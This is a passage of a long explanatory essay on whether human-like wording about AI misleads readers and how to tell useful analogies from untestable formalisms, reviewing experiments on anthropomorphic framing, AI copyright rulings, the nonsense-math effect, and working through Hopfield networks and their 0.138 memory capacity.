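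Ball thinks journalists saw what they expected to see, an official-sounding statement from an official-looking account. They made that mistake before choosing any verb, but when they wrote "Grok says", they passed it on to readers by presenting the statement as testimony. Freire and colleagues point out that verbs like "say" encourage people to treat the subject as a speaker who means something. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) correctly explained that a user had requested the apology, but still stated in its opening sentence that Grok had "admitted" to generating the images.

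Lawyers have made the same mistake. In a complaint against Google, the publishers Hachette and Cengage wrote that Gemini had "confirmed" that its training data included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. A person generally knows which books they have read, but Ball objects that a model has no access to its training data and so can't look up whether a book was in it. Long passages reproduced word for word, of the kind Cooper and colleagues measured, would be much better evidence than Gemini's answer.

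### Schoolchildren in court

Copyright cases have also depended on a comparison with people. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on whether AI companies may train language models on books without the authors' permission. US law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", and one factor courts weigh is the effect on the market for the original. The authors argued that the models would flood the market with competing books.

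In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup told the plaintiffs that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria explicitly rejected the comparison, writing that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

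Mary Hesse recommended sorting the relations that carry over in any analogy from those that don't. Here, both a child and a model can become better at writing through exposure to existing books, and both can then produce text that copies none of them. But if a class of 30 children grew up and each wrote a novel every two years, they would produce 15 novels a year, and one person with a chatbot could produce that many in a weekend. The children also own their skills, whereas a company sells access to the model. The authors complained about the number of competing books, and the analogy fails on that point. Alsup could still be right that copyright law doesn't protect authors from this kind of competition, but that legal argument doesn't depend on the comparison with schoolchildren.

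The comparison affected the judges' reasoning more than the outcomes. Alsup held that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, Meta, but he did so because the authors in that case had presented no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would hurt their sales. He thought that authors with better evidence would often win, which makes the dispute depend on sales figures rather than on a metaphor.

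### Human-like wording and readers' opinions

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects a wide range of opinions about AI. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science and had them read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions, so that some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

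Participants answered questions before and after reading, and had to get at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. That left 815 people. The question about AI's overall effect on society was the same both times, which makes the results easy to compare. The scale has five points, and higher is more positive:

| Reading | People answering | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 174 | 2.20 | 2.33 |
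| Language models, plain wording | 160 | 1.84 | 1.97 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 189 | 2.13 | 2.23 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 187 | 2.05 | 2.09 |
| Warnings about AI | 97 | 2.25 | 1.85 |

Both versions of the language-model articles raised opinions by the same 0.13 points, while the warnings lowered them by 0.40.

Hou and colleagues assessed the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of no effect means the results are five times as probable if wording has no effect as they are if it has an effect of roughly the size the researchers considered plausible. Someone who initially considered both possibilities equally likely would then put the probability of no effect at 5/6, or 83%. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors from 3.82 to 9.17. These outcomes included who is responsible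 for harm, whether people will lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace experts. The exception was whether AI will match human teachers, for which the evidence was inconclusive, with a factor of 1.78.

For the warnings, the factor in favor of a change was 147,324 for opinions on AI's effect on society and 36.87 for opinions on the effectiveness of safety testing. So a single reading session can change opinions, and the experiment was able to detect it. Participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, which could explain the change on that topic. But the other four groups answered the same questions as the warnings group and became slightly more confident in testing, so the warnings probably did lower confidence.

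The evidence against an effect of wording is only moderate. Hou and colleagues count factors between 3 and 10 as moderate and those below 3 as inconclusive. The factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. When they halved that size, the number of outcomes favoring no effect fell from seven to two of the 13 for language models, and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The experiment is therefore evidence against a noticeable effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

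Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation with a chatbot, to see whether reading human-like language made them use it themselves. They report "strong evidence" that the warnings had this effect, but the factor was only 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own rule. The study was also limited to one reading session and to participants in the United States whose main language was English. The plain versions kept terms such as "AI" and "deep learning", so the experiment didn't test the names that critics since McDermott have complained about most.

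An earlier study of trust, co-written by Bender and Inie, supports the same conclusion. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of invented products of the same type, one described in human-like terms and one plainly, and asked which they would trust more. When choosing for themselves, people showed no clear preference, picking the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51%). The figure was almost identical when they were asked which product would work better for most users.

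The exceptions were personal assistants and recommender systems, for which about 56% of the choices went to the human-like description. Both results stay significant after a correction for testing eight types of product, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. People may prefer a human-like description of an assistant because assistants are usually human. But nobody in the study used the products, and preferring one advertisement to another is weak evidence that someone would over-rely on a chatbot.

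### Who gets the blame

If calling software an agent makes it seem responsible for harm, its maker might seem less responsible. Petersen and Almor tested this on 122 students in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025). The students read about a medical chatbot, "Dr. A.I.", whose advice put several people in hospital. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the dangerous cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I.

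When the AI was the agent, the students rated its responsibility at an average of 49.9 out of 100, compared with 49.1 in the other version. They rated the company's responsibility at 72.1 and 69.3, so the company also got slightly more blame when the AI was the agent. Petersen and Almor argue that these averages are misleading because many students gave extreme ratings. Using a statistical model that included the students' experience with AI, they found that the agent wording increased the AI's share of blame among less experienced students (p = 0.032). It also reduced the company's share, but mainly among more experienced students. If the wording moved blame from the company to the AI, we would expect both changes in the same people. The finding needs a larger study before anyone relies on it in court.

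Describing AI more bluntly as human-like has a clearer effect on readers. In an experiment reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, some participants read about an AI tool that a human artist had used, and others read about an AI artist with human-like agency. The second group assigned the AI more responsibility. But the two descriptions differed in content as well as wording. The second group was told that the software did most of the work, so readers who believed this may have drawn a sensible conclusion.

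### The metaphors people choose

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they collected 11,790 usable answers to the prompt "AI is like ___". The most common were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Only 0.5% chose a thief. One participant compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time, and another compared it to a dog that might suddenly bite.

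Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like a metaphor is by using a language model to compare the probability of "he" or "she" with that of "it". For "AI is a teacher", "He is a teacher" is far more probable than "It is a teacher", so the metaphor counts as human-like. Over the period, the share of such metaphors rose by 34%. A separate measure of warmth rose by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. Comparisons with friends and teachers became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common.

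This method measures the noun a person chooses, which may not reveal what they believe. Someone who says that AI is like a librarian may mean only that it finds things. Still, people's metaphors were related to how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. But people who already trust AI may choose friendlier comparisons.

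Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which readers were more likely to prefer rehabilitation to punishment when crime was described as a "virus" than when it was described as a "beast". That would be evidence that metaphors can change opinions. However, when Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 and added a version without a metaphor, they found that the metaphor had no effect on which policies people preferred.

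News writers may also describe AI in human terms less often than critics suppose. Researchers at Iowa State University examined how news writers use mental verbs, such as "learns" and "knows", with "AI" and "ChatGPT". According to News From The States, they were surprised to find that writers didn't typically describe AI in human terms, and didn't always use even "learns" as they would for a person. Whether a verb implies a mind depends on context. "AI needs a lot of electricity" no more implies that AI has a mind than "the car needs oil" implies that a car does. The researchers did not measure readers' reactions, but SciTechDaily reports their suggestion that future work could check whether even infrequent human-like wording has an outsized effect. The study also concerns what journalists write about chatbots, and many people now read far more text written by chatbots, which call themselves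 "I", than news about them.

### Equations that impress readers

Lipton and Steinhardt had only an anecdote to suggest that equations sway reviewers. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, ran an experiment, reported in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the summaries of two published papers from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among islanders and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson chose one of the two summaries at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. None of the equation's symbols corresponded to anything in the summary.

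| Field of degree | People | Extra points for the summary with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is real but modest. Individual ratings varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points. Experience of reading research did not protect people from the effect. Those who had read more than 100 reports showed it at least as strongly as those who had read 10 to 100. Mathematical training may have protected the first group, but Eriksson points out that the groups could differ in other ways. That group had only 69 people, so a true effect of up to about 3 points among them is also possible.

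Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Eriksson's experiment, though its result is widely cited. The closest evidence concerns brain science. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, had 430 people rate explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant sentence about the brain. The sentence raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, much as Eriksson's equation did. The researchers also cite an analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. But 887 students in their own classes over 15 years rated a good explanation lower with the irrelevant sentence (an average of 0.28) than without it (0.83), on a scale from −2 to 2.

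Dense notation may also affect how chatbots judge the theories people ask them to check. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared AI graders' scores for university-level proofs with the number of mathematical symbols and commands in each proof. Two of the graders, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave slightly higher scores to denser proofs, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. Density therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in each grader's scores. Good proofs might simply contain more mathematics, but a third grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, showed no significant correlation. Amateur theorists who ask a chatbot to check their equations thus have some reason to choose it carefully.

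### How far the charge holds

There is little experimental evidence that human-like wording in an article generally makes readers misjudge AI. Two large studies, one of them run by critics of such wording, looked for this effect and mostly didn't find it. The evidence is stronger where the wording changes the story, as with the AI artist, or where people treat a chatbot's output as testimony. Grok's apology misled professional reporters, and experiments on adjectives and verbs don't address that kind of error.

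Slow effects remain untested, and an hour of reading can't show what years of seeing "the AI decided" might do. Even a tiny shift could matter across a whole population. Researchers could change the wording in people's news feeds for several months and then observe their behavior, such as how often they check a chatbot's answer before acting on it. They should also include the dismissive metaphors, because nobody in these studies tested whether readers who are told that a chatbot is a parrot go on to underestimate what it can do.

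## How to tell a useful analogy from an untestable formalism

How well a metaphor fits a system is a separate question from whether it misleads readers. Philosophers have worked out how to judge fit, mostly by studying analogies that scientists have used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces the standard terms to the economist John Maynard Keynes and credits the philosopher Mary Hesse with developing the theory further. The positive analogy is what we know the two systems share, the negative analogy is what we know differs between them, and the neutral analogy is what we know about the familiar system but have not yet checked in the other one.

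In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity people made in laboratories, such as its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. He also knew that metal points attract laboratory electricity, but not whether they attract lightning. That property belonged to the neutral analogy, the part of a comparison we don't yet know to be true or false, which can teach us something new but can also turn out to be wrong. Franklin wrote, "Let the experiment be made," and in 1752 experimenters near Paris drew sparks from a storm cloud with a pointed iron rod.

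### Relations matter more than features

Hesse held that in an acceptable scientific analogy, the features must be causally connected within the familiar system, and the two systems can't differ in anything essential to that connection. A long list of similarities wasn't enough for her. These conditions are a little too strict, because Franklin knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth, and analogies in mathematics don't involve causes.

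An analogy can be productive even when it breaks Hesse's rule about essential differences. *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science* (Gentner and Jeziorski, 1993) describes how the French scientist Sadi Carnot compared a heat engine to a waterfall in 1824. The power of a waterfall depends on the amount of water and the height of the fall, and Carnot reasoned that the power of an engine depends on the amount of heat and the difference in temperature. A waterfall's power is exactly proportional to its height. Carnot asked whether the same was true of heat, or whether heat falling from 100 to 50 degrees gives more or less power than the same amount of heat falling from 50 to 0.

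Physicists now know that the best possible engine turns a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the higher and lower temperatures measured from absolute zero. That is 13.4% for the first fall and 15.5% for the second. But an engine uses up some of its heat, whereas all the water that enters a waterfall comes out at the bottom. Hesse argued that comparing heat to a fluid was no longer acceptable once physicists discovered this, but by then the comparison had led Carnot to a good question.

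The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed in *Structure-Mapping* that an analogy carries over the relations between things, not their individual features. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system was useful because in both, a heavy central body attracts lighter ones, which makes them revolve around it. The Sun's yellow color does not carry over to the nucleus. Gentner's theory also gives more weight to connected relations, such as attraction and the revolving it causes, than to isolated ones.

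Surface features strongly influence which comparisons people think of. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to argue by analogy about a situation that matched the plot of a film they had seen. 70% of them used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but only 30% did when it didn't. This may be one reason a program that chats in the first person reminds people of a person.

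Shared structure isn't enough to justify an analogy's prediction either. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same color as" and "has the same length as" follow the same logical rules. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore requires a clear connection in the familiar system between the known similarities and the predicted one, and no known difference that would break this connection in the other system. Suppose someone argues that a chatbot can't solve a new problem because it is like a parrot. A parrot can't solve one by talking because it repeats sounds it has heard. A chatbot that composes new sentences doesn't share that limitation, so the conclusion needs a different argument.

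According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found a general rule that separates good arguments by analogy from bad ones. Any set of tests is therefore a list of questions to discuss and can't be used to calculate a score.

### Hopfield's network and the magnet

One analogy from physics produced a precise number that other researchers could check. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a memory that could recover a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from one author's name and the year. He used a network of simple units, called neurons, that behave like the atoms in a magnet. Each neuron is on (+1) or off (−1) under the influence of the others, just as each atom points up or down.

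To store a set of patterns in N neurons, the network gives each pair of neurons, i and j, a connection of strength

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

Here ξᵢ is the state of neuron i in a pattern, and the sum runs over all the patterns. (This is the notation of later papers; Hopfield used 1 and 0.) Two neurons that usually agree get a positive connection, and two that usually disagree get a negative one. To recall a pattern, the network picks a neuron, multiplies every other neuron's state by its connection to that neuron, and adds up the results. It sets the neuron to +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative, then picks another.

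Suppose four neurons store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), and the network starts at (+1, −1, −1, −1), with an error in the second place. Each of the other three neurons contributes +¼ to the second neuron's total, so it switches to +1. The other three keep their values whatever the update order, so the network recovers the stored pattern.

The physics explains why the network always settles. Hopfield gave the network an energy, −½ Σ JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ, where Sᵢ is the current state of neuron i. This is the formula for the energy of a simple magnet. No update can raise the energy, so the network can't keep changing forever. In the example, the energy falls from 0 to −1.5. Stored patterns are therefore attractors in the exact sense, as long as there aren't too many of them.

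An obvious difference is that two atoms in a magnet influence each other equally, while two brain cells usually don't. The proof that the energy never rises depends on this equality, so Hopfield simulated networks of 30 neurons with random, unequal connections. In one such network, 50 different starting points all led to the same two or three end states. Networks occasionally cycled or wandered within a small region instead of settling, but they still mostly behaved like memories.

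Hopfield also compared recall with chance. With five patterns stored in 30 neurons, a network started within five errors of a pattern returned to it more than 90% of the time. At 12 errors it did so only about 20% of the time. (Chance would give 10%, because the mirror image of each pattern is also stable, which makes ten possible destinations.)

The neutral analogy included the number of patterns the network could hold. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, the network recalled five patterns almost perfectly. With 15 patterns, it recalled about half with fewer than five errors and got the rest badly wrong, so the limit seemed to be about 0.15 patterns per neuron.

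### The calculation of 0.138

Physicists already had methods for a similar problem. In a spin glass, some pairs of atoms tend to line up and others tend to point in opposite directions, with no regular pattern. Storing many random patterns gives a Hopfield network much the same mixture of connections. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used the spin-glass methods to calculate how well a very large network recalls a pattern. They found

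m = erf(m / √(2αr))

The overlap m is 1 if every neuron is right and 0 if the result is no better than chance. The number of patterns per neuron is α, and r measures how strongly feedback within the network amplifies the interference from the other patterns. The function erf rises smoothly from 0 toward 1.

With 100 patterns per 1,000 neurons, the solution has about 1 neuron in 1,000 wrong. With 138 patterns, it has about 15 in 1,000 wrong. Above that, the only solution is m = 0, so the theory predicts that recall fails suddenly rather than gradually. Adding a few patterns to a nearly full network makes all the patterns hard to recover, not just the new ones.

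The calculation used the replica method, in which physicists work with several copies of a system and then let the number of copies shrink to zero. This method isn't mathematically rigorous, so the simulations were a real check on the result. Early simulations put the limit at 0.144 ± 0.009. Crisanti, Amit and Gutfreund then refined the theory and also got 0.144, which seemed to settle the matter. But in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, Steffan and Kühn reported that they couldn't reproduce this refinement. They got 0.1382, and an independent check they had invited confirmed their result.

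Stiefvater, Müller and Kühn (1996), in *Averaging and finite-size analysis for disorder*, argued that earlier teams had averaged their simulation results in the wrong way, and ran new simulations with up to 5,120 neurons. Recall ended with an overlap of either about 0.95, which means 2.5% of the neurons were wrong, or about 0.3, which means 35% were. As the networks got larger, the results separated more cleanly into success below the limit and failure above it, as expected in a phase transition. The researchers estimated the limit at 0.141, with a margin of 0.0015. This still differed from the theoretical value by about three patterns per 1,000 neurons, a difference that could be checked because the theory and the simulations both gave values for the same measurable quantity.

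### Seven tests

Hopfield's network suggests a test for other borrowed theories. People should be able to measure each symbol directly or use a fixed rule to connect it to something they can measure. Otherwise, the theory's supporters can choose whatever value makes it fit. Anyone can find m in a simulated Hopfield network by counting. If 980 of 1,000 neurons match the stored pattern and 20 don't, m is (980 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 0.96. Physicists can't observe a quantum amplitude directly, but quantum theory has a fixed rule for turning amplitudes into probabilities, which they can compare with counts.

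Checking that the units agree is the easiest test and the weakest. It rules out E = mc³ but not E = 2mc². A formula whose terms are all pure numbers, such as scores from 0 to 1, passes automatically.

Drew McDermott's advice to give the parts of a program neutral names also works for theories, as long as we keep the instructions for measuring each term. If we call Hopfield's memories "stable states", the limit is still 0.138, and we lose only the suggestion that the network remembers things as a person does. A theory can pass this test and still be false. A suggestive name can also help a researcher at the start, because thinking about memory leads to asking how a system could recover something from a partial clue.

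The next step is to ask which outcome would count against the claim, preferably before the results are known. If large simulated networks had recalled 200 patterns per 1,000 neurons almost perfectly, that would have been strong evidence against Amit and colleagues' calculation. One failed prediction may not be decisive. If a general principle rules out nothing by itself, as defenders of the free energy principle say of theirs, the specific models built on it must make predictions that could fail.

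A successful prediction means little if a plainer account would have succeeded too. In the 19th century, physicists compared the atoms in a glowing gas to tuning forks, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, led them to look for musical overtones among the lines of the gas's spectrum. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney reported that the frequencies of three hydrogen lines are in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, as if they were high overtones of a single note. But if we allow overtones up to the 70th, there are about 1,500 ratios between 0 and 1, so almost any two lines will come close to one of them. In 1881 Arthur Schuster examined measured spectra and found such ratios no more often than chance would produce. Quantum theory later explained the lines. A theory that predicts no better than its rival may still be worth keeping if it is simpler or covers more cases.

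Every theorem simplifies, but a proof can still support a claim about the system people use if the differences between that system and the one in the proof don't affect the conclusion. Amit and colleagues' figure of 0.138 memories per neuron strictly applies to infinitely large networks, but Stiefvater and colleagues showed that it is nearly right for 5,120 neurons. It would be a mistake to apply the figure to a brain or a language model, because it holds for random patterns and Hopfield's way of setting the connections. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* describes another way of setting them that lets the number of patterns grow exponentially with the size of the network, at least for some structured sets of patterns.

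The last test is to remove the borrowed theory and see whether any predictions are lost. Without the spin-glass mathematics, researchers would still have had Hopfield's simulations and a rough estimate of the errors, but not a precise limit or an explanation of the sudden collapse. But removing the spins from Johnson and Huo's tipping formula changes none of the numbers. Some analogies, however, are useful early on because they help researchers form a question. The waterfall helped Carnot ask about the efficiency of engines, although nobody needs it to calculate that efficiency today.

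### The tests applied to the nine cases

Most of the cases contain several claims, so the table takes one from each.

| Claim | Where it passes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The brain obeys a resonance equation | Its author names results that would count against the theory | Nobody can measure ψ, a constant with units is missing, and the named results don't depend on the equation |
| AI creativity can't exceed 0.25 | The units agree, since every term is a pure number | No measure of effectiveness works for both people and models, and nothing could exceed the cap if novelty means 1 − E |
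| Hallucination is inevitable | Every term in the proof has an exact definition | The proof doesn't cover chatbots that look things up or decline to answer |
| A formula predicts when a chatbot's answers turn bad | Researchers can measure its vectors in open models | It describes one attention head, and its tests lack a strong baseline |
| Living things minimize free energy | Anyone can calculate F after specifying a generative model | The principle by itself rules out no behavior |
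| Neural networks learn by compressing their input | It made a risky prediction about networks that people could train | The binned number didn't measure mutual information, and the prediction failed for many networks |
| Abilities emerge in phase transitions as models grow | Researchers can measure the test scores | All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, and nobody showed the sharpening that physicists look for |
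| A chatbot is a superposition of characters | The calculation still works if we rename the amplitudes "weights" | There are many ways to divide a model into characters, and ordinary probability makes the same predictions |
| A chatbot is a stochastic parrot | Language models do sample text according to probabilities | Without an operational definition of meaning, no achievement could count against it |

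The tests detect different kinds of fault, so adding up passes and failures would be misleading. The compression claim was wrong as a general rule, but researchers could show this only because the claim was precise enough to check.

### Repairing a claim about a "semantic field"

Sometimes a vague claim contains an observation worth testing. Suppose someone writes, "The conversation's semantic field gains coherence." The word "field" is a problem because a field has a value at every point of space, and a conversation has no obvious space for it to fill. But the author may mean that the messages seemed to fit together better as the conversation went on, which we can try to measure.

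Software can turn each message into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the messages are in meaning. We could average the similarity of neighboring messages in messages 1 to 10 of a conversation, and again in messages 41 to 50. Suppose the average rises from 0.42 to 0.55. That wouldn't be enough to confirm the author's claim, because the conversation may just have settled on one topic, and messages about the same topic resemble one another in any order.

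To find out, we shuffle the messages within each group of ten and measure again. We shuffle the user's messages and the chatbot's messages separately, because two messages by the same writer may resemble each other in style. Shuffling keeps the messages' topic, vocabulary and length, and removes only how each one follows from the last.

| Average similarity of neighbors | Messages 1–10 | Messages 41–50 | Change |
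|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.42 | 0.55 | +0.13 |
| Shuffled | 0.36 | 0.49 | +0.13 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

In this conversation, the whole rise also appears in the shuffled text. The topic narrowed, but the messages didn't follow from one another any better than before.

One conversation proves little, so the author needs a prediction about many of them, such as "In 200 conversations of at least 50 messages, the difference between original and shuffled order will rise by an average of at least 0.03." If the change varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 200 has a standard error of 0.10 ÷ √200, or about 0.007. The 95% margin is about twice that, 0.014. The author could agree beforehand to drop the claim if the whole 95% range falls below 0.03. The claim would then fail if the average rise were 0.004, with a range from −0.010 to 0.018,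 and pass if it were 0.05, with a range from 0.036 to 0.064.

Even a pass would be limited evidence, because people may abandon conversations that stop making sense, so those that reach 50 messages might be the ones that were becoming more coherent anyway. The author could check this by comparing the early parts of long and short conversations. Coherence could also rise because a language model has more earlier text to draw on as a conversation goes on. To justify the word "field", the author would have to say what space it fills and derive a prediction that this explanation doesn't make.

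The repaired claim is much less exciting than the original. The author may object that it isn't what they meant, which is fair if they can describe another observation that would express their meaning better.

### When the tests ask too much

The second step in eggsyntax's guide is to run an experiment with a registered prediction. Charlie Steiner raised a good objection to this on LessWrong. Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, fit curves to data and explain other people's results. A theory that makes the same predictions as the current one in a simpler way can also be an advance. eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that if the guide mentioned these exceptions, people fooled by a chatbot would assume their own theories were among them.

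Charles Darwin is the usual example of someone who explained known facts. In an 1860 letter, he wrote that the analogy with selective breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". The real test was whether natural selection explained a large number of facts. This order of work differs from the one in eggsyntax's guide, but it still requires the tests.

The Galápagos and Cape Verde islands have similar soils and climates, but the Galápagos species resemble those of South America, and the Cape Verde species resemble those of Africa. This is what we should expect if Darwin was right that their ancestors came from the nearest mainland and then changed. If each species had instead been created separately for its surroundings, we might expect the two groups of islands to have similar species. Darwin also said his theory would fail if there were a complex organ that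 could not have formed through many small changes. Known facts can therefore test a theory, provided they could have turned out differently and its author didn't simply adjust it to fit each one.

Another objection is that scientists would have thrown away good theories if they had given them up at the first failure. In the early 19th century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity with a new theory of gravity.

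The philosopher Imre Lakatos concluded that we should judge a whole research program over time, not a single prediction. Its supporters may protect their central ideas by changing other assumptions. If the changes lead to new predictions and some come true, as with Neptune, the program is making progress. If each change only explains away the latest failure, the program is degenerating. This is a fairer way to judge the free energy principle than asking for one decisive experiment. We can check whether models based on it get better at predicting things that rival models don't.

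Lakatos's standard sets no deadline for abandoning a research program, and one that looks hopeless may recover. He accepted that people could reasonably keep working on such a program, but thought they should admit its poor record. An amateur theorist can do this by keeping a public list of predictions, including those that failed, because it is easy to remember only the successes without one.

New ideas also need time before anyone can test them properly. In the 1760s Joseph Priestley noticed no electrical force inside a hollow charged sphere. Gravity would also vanish inside a hollow shell, because it weakens with the square of the distance, so Priestley suggested that electrical forces follow the same law. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published direct measurements in 1785. Until then, Priestley's analogy gave others a good reason to investigate the law, but not to treat it as established.

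The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between saying that an idea is worth investigating and saying that it is probably true. The second claim requires more testing. Someone who suspects that conversations contain a "semantic field" could reasonably ask other people whether the pattern is worth studying before collecting 200 conversations, but would need the results before announcing that the field exists.
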